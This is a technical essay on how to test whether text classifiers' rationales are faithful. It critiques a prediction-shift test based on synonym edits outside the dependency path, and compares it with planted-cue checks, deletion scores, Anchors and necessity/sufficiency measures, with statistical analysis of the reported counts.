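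The test needs the path synonym as a baseline because a classifier may react to any disturbance on the path, regardless of its effect on the meaning. In the document systems, antonyms changed labels more often than synonyms did, by about 7 percentage points for SSAN, 5 to 6 for DocuNet, EIDER and ATLOP with RoBERTa, and 3 for KD and ATLOP with BERT. ATLOP with BERT lost the most predictions when the evidence disappeared, but two thirds of its response to antonyms could be a response to edits in general. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of edit affected different sets of relations.

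Chen, Chen and Zhou could make the synonym edit for 5,321 relations but the antonym edit for only 2,002, because many words have no antonym in WordNet. "Interacts" has no everyday opposite either. A tester would have to write replacements by hand or with a language model, then check that they change the relation.

Edits to the dependency path are also hard to compare with edits to the rest of the sentence, because the path may contain only one word that the tester can edit, while a long sentence has many off-path words. Editing a tenth of the words in each part would change very different numbers of words, and editing one word in each would change a much larger share of the path. If the label changes more often after edits to the path, the tester still can't be sure that the path matters more as a whole, because many off-path words might each have a small influence that adds up.

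These edits complement the established scores for necessity and sufficiency, which remove words instead of replacing them.

### Adding noise to the training data

Replacing words before training answers a related question, which is whether the marked words are the ones a classifier *should* learn from. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start from a simplified model. A hidden factor $z$ influences two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only $x_1$ affects the label $y$:

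$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

Each $u$ is random variation. In a film review, $x_1$ might be words of praise and $x_2$ the film's genre. Genre doesn't make a review positive, but in one collection of reviews "romance" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones.

With enough data, a linear regression gives $x_1$ the weight $a$ and $x_2$ the weight 0. If noise with variance $s^2$ obscures $x_1$, however, $x_2$ becomes useful as an indirect clue. When $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the other variances are 1, the weights are

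$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s^2}{3+2s^2}$$

Without noise, the weight on the evidence is 1 and the weight on the genre is 0. With $s^2 = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise increases they approach 0 and 0.5. A model trained on noisy evidence therefore learns to rely on the genre, which won't help it classify restaurant reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this with film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion, changing only what was necessary. The researchers counted the changed words as the rationale. In the training data, they replaced a growing share of either the rationale or the other words with random words, then trained new classifiers and tested them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of local businesses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all of the rationale or all of the other words.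 The SVM is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Rationale | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | Other words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Rationale | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Kaushik and colleagues found that replacing the rationale hurt performance about as much as replacing the other words on film reviews, but far more on Yelp reviews. This suggests that the other words in film reviews contain clues that work only for films, while the rationale contains evidence that is useful elsewhere. The results did not follow this pattern when the rationale was selected using attention weights or a feature attribution method.

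The size of the rationale complicates the comparison. Reviews contain many more unmarked words than marked ones, so replacing all the unmarked words changes much more of the text. In a second experiment, with pairs of sentences, Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these had more marked words than unmarked ones. Replacing the rationale lowered accuracy on similar data by about 20 points, compared with 6 for replacing the other words. The researchers suspect that this gap was so much larger than for the reviews because of the unequal numbers of marked and unmarked words.

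Adding noise to the training data also can't show which words an existing classifier uses, because training at each noise level produces a new classifier. For the 2021 study, this method could help show whether the path is a good rationale for chemical–protein sentences, but not whether a particular BERT model relies on the path.

### Planting a cue

A tester can check the prediction-shift test itself by applying it to a classifier whose cue is already known. Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers to evaluate feature attribution methods:

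1. Choose a cue, such as a single token, two tokens that count only when they occur together, or two tokens in a certain order.
2. Insert the cue into copies of some training texts and give each copy the label that the cue determines. These copies made the training data 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the expanded data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue.

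The model trained on the expanded data should be right almost every time, which would show that it learned the cue. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance, which would show that nothing else in the new texts predicts the label. In the study, models trained with the cue had an accuracy of at least 99.7 per cent on these texts, and those trained without it had 50 per cent. The cue-trained models' accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell, so they had learned the cue in addition to their normal task.

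The tester could plant a cue outside the path. The count should rise, because the classifier now relies on an off-path word. If it doesn't, the test is too insensitive to detect this reliance. Bastings and colleagues used invented tokens, which have no synonyms, but they note that ordinary words also work if the data contains no counterexamples. The tester could also plant a feature that synonym swaps don't change, such as a comma before the first tag. The count would then probably stay the same, which would confirm in a trained model that the test misses such features.

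The tester should try several kinds of cue, because success with an easy cue may not carry over to harder ones. One attribution method always ranked a single planted token first in an older type of neural network. When the cue was two tokens that mattered only in combination, the method ranked the right tokens at the top as little as 35 per cent of the time.

Planted cues show what the test can detect but not what an ordinary classifier relies on. A model that has learned an artificial rule with no exceptions may also be more sensitive to its cue than a model that combines many weak cues is to any one of them.

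### What a prediction shift can refute

If a classifier's label depends only on the rationale, editing the other words cannot change the label. A single prediction shift therefore proves that something outside the rationale influenced the label, but only a valid edit shows that this influence matters for ordinary sentences.

An unchanged label is much weaker evidence. Suppose a classifier relies on one off-path word in each sentence, the test has a 20 per cent chance of replacing this word, and every replacement changes the label. The chance of no shifts in 20 sentences is

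$$0.8^{20} \approx 1\%$$

Twenty unchanged labels would therefore be good evidence against this kind of classifier. But neither the constant rule nor the verb rule produces a shift in any sentence, so testing more sentences can't distinguish them.

All twelve counts in the 2021 study were above zero, so by Su and colleagues' definition the path was not a completely faithful rationale on any of the three corpora, with or without contrastive pre-training. To show that this training had made the path more influential, they would have needed to change the path.

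## What else can raise or lower the count

Two classifiers can rely on the same words and still have different prediction-shift counts. In the 2021 study, only some of the models had been trained on the kind of edit used in the test. The models may also have differed in confidence, and they did not all output the same number of relations. The count also depends on how many edits the tester tries and on chance.

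### Practice on the test's own edits

Su and colleagues used the same kind of off-path synonym edits for contrastive pre-training and for the test. Many of the swaps probably occurred in both, because WordNet offers the same few synonyms for a common word. The models without contrastive pre-training had not been trained on such edits.

A lower count may therefore mean only that the model has learned which words WordNet treats as equivalent. For example, if the classifier that looks for the word "show" is trained to treat "demonstrate" the same way, swapping one for the other will no longer change its label. Its count falls, but its label still depends entirely on an off-path word.

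The experiments on fickle and obstinate models had a similar overlap, because Chen, Ji and Evans drew the synonyms for training and for the attack from the same lists. When they trained with smaller batches, the synonym attack succeeded less often and the antonym attack more often. They suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the synonym edits (overfitting).

A fairer comparison would use edits that neither model was trained on, such as rewording an off-path clause or moving it. If contrastive pre-training teaches a model to ignore off-path words in general, the count should fall for these edits too. A milder check would take models trained on WordNet synonyms and test them with synonyms from another source. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, for example, reuses contrastive pre-training with PubMedBERT but makes the edited copies using the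 Unified Medical Language System, a collection of biomedical vocabularies.

The comparison also needs edits inside the path, to check that the model has not simply become less sensitive to words in general.

Defenders of the 2021 test can reply that the method aims to teach the model to ignore off-path words. A model that also ignores them in new sentences relies less on those words, however it learned to. Training with the edits also makes them more familiar to the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, on text with some words masked, so that a tester who later hides a word gives the model a familiar kind of input.

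But Steerling-8B is trained to restore the masked words. This training does not reward it for giving the same output with and without a word, whereas contrastive pre-training rewards something very close to what the prediction-shift test measures. The reply works best for a claim about one model and one kind of edit. To compare two models, the tester could fine-tune both on sentences with synonyms swapped in, so that both have seen such edits and only one has had contrastive pre-training.

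### Confidence

The count depends partly on how confident a classifier was before the edit. Suppose two classifiers choose between "interaction" and "none", and an edit lowers the probability of "interaction" by 0.1 in both. In the first, the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the label changes and the count is one. In the second, it falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so the label stays the same and the count is zero.

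A measure based on probabilities avoids this threshold. The simplest is the average change in the probability of the original label:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\left|\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i')\,\right|$$

Here $p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to its original label $\hat{y}_i$ on the original sentence, and $p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i')$ is the probability it assigns to that label on the edited copy. In the example, $D$ is 0.1 for both classifiers. $D$ also uses every sentence, while the count uses only the few in which the label changes.

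Counting changed answers and averaging the change in probability can rank real models differently. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One check compared their answers to a question asked alone and alongside a second question. On yes-or-no questions, Nimble-9B changed fewer of its answers than Clef-Flash-9B (4.7 against 9.2 per cent), but its average change in probability was larger (0.087 against 0.077).

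Probabilities barely move when they are close to 0 or 1, so many researchers use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit. In an example from Delaunay, two cues support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a considerable loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Of the two classifiers at the start, the one that kept its label had the larger response in log-odds. Its fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a change of 1.2, while the other's fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is a change of 0.4. But log-odds exaggerate differences between very small probabilities, and Delaunay found that explanations calculated from log-odds were not consistently better on ordinary text. A tester would do well to report both the label changes and at least one measure of how far the output moved.

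One advantage of the count over probabilities is that temperature scaling doesn't change it. Temperature scaling is a common way to correct classifiers that are too confident or not confident enough. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the labels with a probability of 0.9 are correct. In a two-class task, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which changes the probabilities but not the labels. With a constant of 2, Delaunay's 0.989 and 0.943 become 0.905 and 0.802. The fall more than doubles, from about 0.05 to 0.10, although the classifier uses the same words as before.

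This uniform overconfidence therefore can't explain a lower count. The count falls when the gap between the top label and the second most likely label grows faster than the response to the edits. Contrastive pre-training may have caused this, since it also made the models more accurate, but Su and colleagues report no probabilities. With those, a tester could compare the two models on sentences where both start with similar log-odds.

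Such matching could also remove a real difference, because confidence may be related to faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a language model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour. Among the leading commercial models, explanations helped more when the model's stated confidence was high, even though that confidence did not predict whether its answer was correct. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

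### Robustness training and other faithfulness scores

If training against edits made a model's explanations more faithful, other measures of faithfulness should improve too. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested this with adversarial training, in which the training data includes texts altered to fool a classifier. They trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two models (BERT and RoBERTa), four datasets and four attacks.

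Crothers and colleagues measured a score called fidelity by masking the words of a text in order of importance, as ranked by a feature attribution method, until the label changed. The fewer words this took, the higher the score. On a collection of online comments, adversarial training raised BERT's fidelity from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. On film reviews, the score was 49.1 before adversarial training and between 45.4 and 49.9 after it. They found no consistent effect across the datasets, although earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that adversarial training improves such scores.

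Fidelity scores also varied widely without adversarial training. BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good at classifying toxicity in a collection of Wikipedia comments, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But RoBERTa kept the same label throughout masking for 86 per cent of the comments, compared with 9 per cent for BERT. About 91 per cent of the comments were not toxic, and masking words in a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity may therefore reflect a reasonable tendency to keep its label when words are missing.

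A classifier that never changes its label gets a perfect prediction-shift count but scores poorly on fidelity. These results do not contradict each other, because the two measures edit different words. But a general tendency to keep the same label improves the prediction-shift count and worsens fidelity, whatever words the classifier uses.

Scores based on probabilities are not safe for comparing models either. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why with two models that simply add up the weights of four words. One model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both outputs start at 1. A tester removes the words one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the fall in output after each removal:

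$$\frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0}{4} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0}{4} = 0.90$$

The explanation is perfect in both cases because it consists of the model's actual weights, yet the model that relies mostly on one word gets the better score. In trained classifiers, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They recommend adjusting scores for each model's limits, even when two models differ only in the random choices made during training.

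This adjustment often changed which model appeared more faithful, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unadjusted scores across models, and some of these studies use the comparison to argue that a kind of training makes models more interpretable. Edin and colleagues suspect that measures based on label changes have a similar fault, because a model that relies on few words needs fewer removals before its label changes.

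The number of words a classifier uses could raise or lower the count in a prediction-shift test. If a label depends on one word outside the rationale, most edited copies leave that word unchanged. If it depends a little on each of twenty such words, nearly every copy changes some of them, but the combined effect may be too small to change the label.

Recent studies give no reason to expect faithfulness scores to rise and fall with accuracy or robustness. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five large language models. Faithfulness scores and calibration often got worse, and could change considerably even when accuracy held steady. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training of image classifiers produces explanations that highlight fewer pixels and change less when noise is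 added to the image, but that can be less stable relative to the model's output. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that such training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images.

### The number of relations reported

If "nonnegative" in the 2021 definition refers to the predicted label, a classifier that reports fewer relations has fewer chances to produce a shift. Without contrastive pre-training, BioBERT reports about 3,550 relations on ChemProt, according to the earlier estimate from recall and precision. With contrastive pre-training, recall is 76.0 per cent and precision is 76.6 per cent, which gives about 3,430 relations, or 3 per cent fewer. If the chance of a shift per reported relation had stayed the same, the count would have fallen from 246 to about 238. It fell to 191, so the smaller number of reported relations explains little of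 the 22 per cent drop. In the other five comparisons, the estimated number of reported relations changes by between −3 and +2 per cent.

Wrong reports might affect the count more than correct ones, since a classifier is probably less sure of them and an edit can overturn them more easily. By the same method, BioBERT's wrong reports on ChemProt fell by 12 per cent, from about 910 to 800. So even if every shift had come from a wrong report, this decrease would explain only about half of the drop in the count.

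### How many edits the tester tries

Su and colleagues made one edited copy of each test sentence. For a 30-word sentence, the copy has three replacements. If 25 of the words are off the path and all of them have synonyms, the chance that the copy changes a particular off-path word is 3/25, or 12 per cent. A classifier could depend entirely on that word and still pass the test on this sentence 88 per cent of the time.

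With $k$ independently edited copies, the chance that at least one of them changes the word is

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^k$$

If the classifier relies on one word outside the rationale, the chance that at least one edited copy replaces it is about 72 per cent with ten copies and 92 per cent with twenty. If either of two such words is enough to produce the prediction, the same copy has to replace both. The chance of getting at least one such copy is 1 per cent with a single copy and only 18 per cent with twenty.

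Extra copies also bring more bad edits. At the rate of sound replacements that Zheng and colleagues found, all three replacements in a copy would be sound about 75 per cent of the time, so the chance that twenty copies contain no bad replacement is 0.3 per cent. A tester who counts a sentence whenever *any* copy changes the label would therefore count many sentences because of a bad edit. The share of copies that change the label is a better measure. On average it is the same for one copy as for twenty, but with twenty it depends less on which words the program picked.

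A tester can search for the most damaging edit instead of picking edits at random. There are 2,300 ways to choose three words out of 25, so if each word has two synonyms, there are 18,400 edited sentences. Suppose that 184 of them, or 1 per cent, change the label. One random edit has a 1 per cent chance of being among them, while a complete search is certain to find them.

In practice, attacks use shortcuts. The synonym attack that Chen, Ji and Evans used starts with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and can replace any number of words. It may still miss an edit that would change the prediction, so some researchers look for a guarantee that covers every allowed combination of synonyms, as *SAFER* (2020) does.

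Random edits are useful for estimating how often an ordinary rewording changes the label, and so for predicting how the classifier will behave on everyday text. A search is better for showing that off-path words can influence the label at all, but it also tends to find edits that change the meaning, so people need to check what it finds.

### Could the drops be chance?

Su and colleagues report one count for each model on each corpus, without a significance test. A rough calculation can still show how much the counts might vary by chance. If shifts are rare and independent of each other, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the difference between two independent counts $C_1$ and $C_2$ is then about $\sqrt{C_1 + C_2}$. For BioBERT on ChemProt, this is $\sqrt{246 + 191} \approx 20.9$, so the fall of 55 is about 2.6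 standard errors.

| Corpus | Model | Fall in count | Standard error | Fall in standard errors | Highest possible value in a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | BioBERT | 55 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| ChemProt | PubMedBERT | 59 | 20.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| DDI | BioBERT | 22 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| DDI | PubMedBERT | 15 | 12.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| AIMed | BioBERT | 18 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| AIMed | PubMedBERT | 15 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

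Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than about two standard errors. Both drops on ChemProt pass this threshold, BioBERT's drop on AIMed is borderline, and the other three fall short. All six counts fell, which is less likely to be chance than any single drop, but the six results are not independent because BioBERT and PubMedBERT share test sentences and extra training data.

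The calculation treats the counts as if they came from different sentences, when in fact each pair of models faced the same ones. McNemar's test makes use of this. It ignores the sentences on which both models had a shift or neither did, and compares the number on which only the model without contrastive pre-training had one, $b$, with the number on which only the model with it did, $c$:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

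For BioBERT on ChemProt, $b-c$ is always 55, but $b+c$ depends on how many sentences produced a shift in both models. If none did, $b+c$ is 437 and $z$ is 2.6, the same as before. If 100 did, $b$ is 146, $c$ is 91 and $z$ is 3.6. If all 191 shifts of the model with contrastive pre-training were on sentences that also produced a shift in the other model, $z$ reaches its upper limit of 7.4. The last column of the table gives this limit for each comparison.

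The rough calculation is therefore conservative on this point, and even the smallest drop might be significant in a paired test. Checking this requires the results for each sentence. The same logic applies to accuracy, which Tropeano and colleagues compared using McNemar's test. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on 2,376 science questions from 76.3 to 74.2 per cent, which was significant. A slightly larger fall, from 62.8 to 59.9 per cent, was not significant on a dataset of 277 examples.

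McNemar's test can also make a result look too certain, because it assumes the examples are independent. AIMed has about three protein pairs per sentence, and examples from the same sentence share most of their words, so one unusual phrase can cause several shifts. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole articles at random from the test set and recalculating the difference each time.

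Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning the same model with a different seed produces a slightly different classifier with its own count. Zhao and Aletras trained each of their classifiers five times, and on a set of biomedical abstracts the F1 score was 82.3, give or take 2.2 points. The F1 gains in the 2021 study, 0.6 to 1.6 points, are smaller than that variation.

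Nobody has published how much prediction-shift counts vary between seeds. If the standard deviation were 25, about a tenth of BioBERT's count on ChemProt, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 35, and the fall of 55 would be only 1.6 times that. With five runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be 16, and the same fall would be 3.5 times that.

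Chen, Ji and Evans found that training BERT with synonyms raised the antonym attack's success rate by an average of almost six points over three runs. The standard deviation was 0.1 points after ordinary training and 1.6 after training with synonyms, so the repeated runs show that the rise is well outside the variation between them.

Su and colleagues already have some of this information for AIMed, because the separate counts for the ten classifiers would show whether the drop occurred in most of them or came mainly from one or two.

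## Other measures that keep some words fixed and vary the rest

Many measures, including the prediction-shift count, keep part of a text fixed, vary the rest and compare the classifier's outputs. They differ in which words stay fixed and in whether the tester deletes the other words, replaces them, or alters the numbers that represent them. The result can be an average over many edits, the worst case that a search finds, or a proof that covers every allowed edit. These choices determine how much a measure depends on the three premises of the 2021 test: that the rationale contains every word that matters, that the edits are sound, and that an unchanged label shows reliance on the rationale.

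### Deleting words

For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores that many later studies use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability a classifier gives its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency measures how much the classifier's predicted probability falls when only the rationale is kept, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good.

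Suppose a classifier gives "interaction" a probability of 0.95 for the whole protein sentence, 0.90 for "interacts" and the two tags alone, and 0.35 for the sentence with "interacts" removed and the tags kept. The sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.60.

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester changes the rationale itself, so the test does not assume that an unchanged label shows reliance. A classifier that reports an interaction for every sentence, always with the same probability, has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which correctly indicates that it does not rely on the rationale. But comprehensiveness can miss reliance on "interacts" if a backup cue such as "directly" keeps the probability high.

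Both scores allow deletions that change the correct label, since they measure only whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. The tester must still assume that the classifier's behaviour on fragments is a fair guide to its behaviour on whole texts. If people or a grammatical rule selected the rationale, a poor score may mean that the rationale lacks a word the classifier rightly uses.

### Comparing with random words

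A sufficiency score of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own, so DeYoung and colleagues also calculated the scores for words ranked at random. The table shows some of their results, averaged over rationales made of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. LIME is a feature attribution method that fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour.

| Dataset | Ranking of words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
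|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Fact checking | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Fact checking | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Sentence pairs | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Sentence pairs | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

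Attention weights have similar sufficiency scores on film reviews (0.097) and fact checking (0.122). The film review score is far better than the score for random words, but on fact checking random words score the same. On sentence pairs, attention picks words that are less sufficient than random ones.

The random baseline matters even more on unfamiliar text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on reviews from one source and tested its explanations on reviews from others. They scaled both scores so that higher is better. In many cases the scores improved, although they had expected the explanations to become less faithful.

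For example, they trained BERT on Yelp reviews and ranked words by attention weights multiplied by the output's sensitivity to those weights. The sufficiency score was 0.32 on new Yelp reviews and 0.45 on sentences from film reviews, but random words scored 0.23 and 0.41, so the method's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. With DeepLift, another attribution method, comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews, but the lead over random words was 0.04 on all three datasets.

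Some methods did worse than random words. When BERT was trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for plain attention and 0.25 for DeepLift. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats the random baseline.

Prediction-shift counts need a similar baseline, from a test that fixes random words instead of the path.

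### Deleting part of each word

Zhao and Aletras point out another weakness of deletion. If two attribution methods both pick "like" and "movie" as the rationale but disagree about which matters more, deleting both words gives the methods the same score.

Their "soft" scores use the importance of every word. If an attribution method gives word $i$ an importance $a_i$ between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number in the word's vector with probability $a_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability $1-a_i$, so it damages the important words most.

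Let $p(\hat{y} \mid X)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the original text, and $p(\hat{y} \mid X')$ its probability for the damaged one. The scores compare the fall in probability with the fall for a blank text, in which every number is zero:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{S' - S_0}{1 - S_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid X) - p(\hat{y} \mid X')\right)}{1 - S_0}$$

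Here $S'$ is 1 minus the fall in probability for the damaged text, and $S_0$ is 1 minus the fall for the blank text. A rise in probability counts as a fall of zero. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the original text, 0.86 for the damaged text and 0.50 for the blank text. Then $S'$ is 0.91, $S_0$ is 0.55, and soft sufficiency is 0.36/0.45, or 0.8. This means the damaged text preserves 80 per cent of the difference in probability between the original text and the blank one.

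To compare soft and ordinary deletion, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each score ranked an attribution method's explanation above a random one. Soft deletion raised this share from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency and from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness. The improvement is clear, but tossing a coin would give 0.5. Ties may account for part of the shortfall, because they count against a score. Some of the attribution methods may also be little better than random.

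The soft scores offer no advantage for a dependency path. A word is either on the path or off it, so its importance is 1 or 0, and the procedure keeps all of the word's numbers or none of them.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) applies the soft scores to larger models, using six language models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed sentences such as one about the sport LeBron James plays. The researchers added the two soft scores together and reported the logarithm of the ratio to a random baseline, so a value below zero means worse than random.

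On this task, attention weights from the last layer averaged −0.04, the best existing method averaged 0.59, and the new method, Noiser, averaged 1.81. Noiser adds noise to the numbers that represent each word, one word at a time, and measures how far the output's probability falls. The soft scores also disturb these numbers, so Noiser's similarity to the test may explain part of its lead.

### Replacing words until the label holds

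*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces words instead of deleting them, and uses a search to find the rationale. An anchor is a set of words that almost always keeps the label the same, whatever the other words are. For the review "This movie is not bad", one sentiment classifier's anchor is "not" and "bad". To check this, a program keeps those two words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with numerical representations similar to those of the words they replace.

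The precision of a set of words $A$ is the share of these altered copies that get the original label:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the original text, and $z$ is drawn at random from the altered texts that keep the words in $A$. The set $A$ is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95.

The search works as follows:

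1. Start with no words fixed.
2. Make new candidate sets by adding one word to each current set.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the classifier on altered copies, with most of the copies going to candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision.
5. If a candidate's precision is reliably above 0.95, save it as an anchor, unless the search has already found one with greater coverage.
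6. Repeat from step 2 until no remaining candidate could have greater coverage than the saved anchor.

Coverage is the probability that a random altered text contains all the words in the set. Adding a word can only lower it, so the search favours short anchors and can discard many candidates early. Each search took between a few seconds and a few minutes. With the settings in the study, the sampling is designed to give at least 95 per cent confidence that the precision meets the threshold.

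An anchor can be very different from what a person would call the evidence. When a system was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a picture of a dog, the anchor for its answer, "dog", was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked about the floor.

Anchors adds words to a rationale until the label holds when the other words are replaced, so it does not assume in advance that the rationale is complete. The replacements may change the correct label, but they must resemble real text. An unchanged label is still ambiguous, but searching for short sets of words helps to interpret it. If a classifier always gives the same label, the empty set already has a precision of 1, so no word counts as evidence.

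Predictions close to the boundary between two labels can have very long anchors. In one example, a model gave a 0.57 probability that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The anchor contained nine of the person's twelve recorded attributes, because almost any change reversed the prediction.

### What one edited copy estimates

The prediction-shift count is closely related to precision. For each test sentence $x_i$, the dependency path plays the role of the anchor, and the altered copies are those that the synonym procedure can produce. Let $q_i$ be the path's precision among these copies. A random copy $x_i'$ changes the label with probability $1-q_i$, so

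$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]\right] = 1 - q_i$$

For one sentence, the test estimates $1-q_i$ from a single sample, and the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over all the sentences in the set $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C}{|T|}\right] = 1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} q_i$$

The count divided by the number of sentences therefore estimates 1 minus the path's average precision. For BioBERT on the chemical–protein sentences, contrastive pre-training raised the estimated average precision from 92.9 to 94.5 per cent. Both figures are below the 95 per cent that Ribeiro and colleagues require of an anchor, even though replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms is a mild edit.

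The average also doesn't show how the shifts are distributed across sentences. The path might have a precision of 93 per cent in every sentence, or 100 per cent in 93 per cent of sentences and zero in the rest, and the expected count would be the same. With twenty copies per sentence, a tester could distinguish the two cases, because only 23 per cent of sentences would keep their label in all twenty copies in the first case ($0.93^{20}$), compared with 93 per cent in the second.

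A tester needs more copies to show that the path is an anchor for one particular sentence. To be 95 per cent confident that its precision is above 95 per cent, the tester would need 59 copies without a single shift. If the precision were only 95 per cent, the chance of 59 unchanged labels in a row would be just under 5 per cent ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$).

### Necessity and sufficiency for each word

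An anchor keeps the label in place, but the classifier might give the same label without it. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) therefore give every word one score for necessity and another for sufficiency. They study hate speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for the hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless.

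Suppose a text has the word $a$ at position $i$ and the classifier $f$ gives it the label $y$. Let $a'$ be a different word, $y'$ the other label, and $c$ a text similar to the original. The notation $c_{i \leftarrow a'}$ means the text $c$ with $a'$ placed at position $i$. The two scores are

$$N = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\; f(c) = y\right)$$

$$S = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\; f(c) = y'\right)$$

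The necessity score $N$ is the chance that replacing the word removes the label, among similar texts that contain the word and have the label. The sufficiency score $S$ is the chance that inserting the word produces the label, among similar texts that have neither the word nor the label.

Calculating these probabilities separately for every word would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues use each edited text for several words at once:

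1. Hide a random selection of words in the original text.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. To estimate a word's necessity, take the texts in which that word was hidden and average the changes in prediction.
5. To estimate its sufficiency, take the texts in which the word stayed and average the predictions, compared with a baseline prediction.

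They generated enough texts to have about 100 for each word. They weighted the averages, giving a text of $n$ words with $k$ replaced a weight proportional to $1/k$ for necessity and $1/(n-k)$ for sufficiency. For example, if replacing "hate" and "women" together changes the label, each word gets half the credit. If "women" is the only original word left and the text is still classified as hateful, "women" gets all the credit.

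This shortcut differs slightly from the definitions because the program does not check that each similar text has the required label before changing the word in question.

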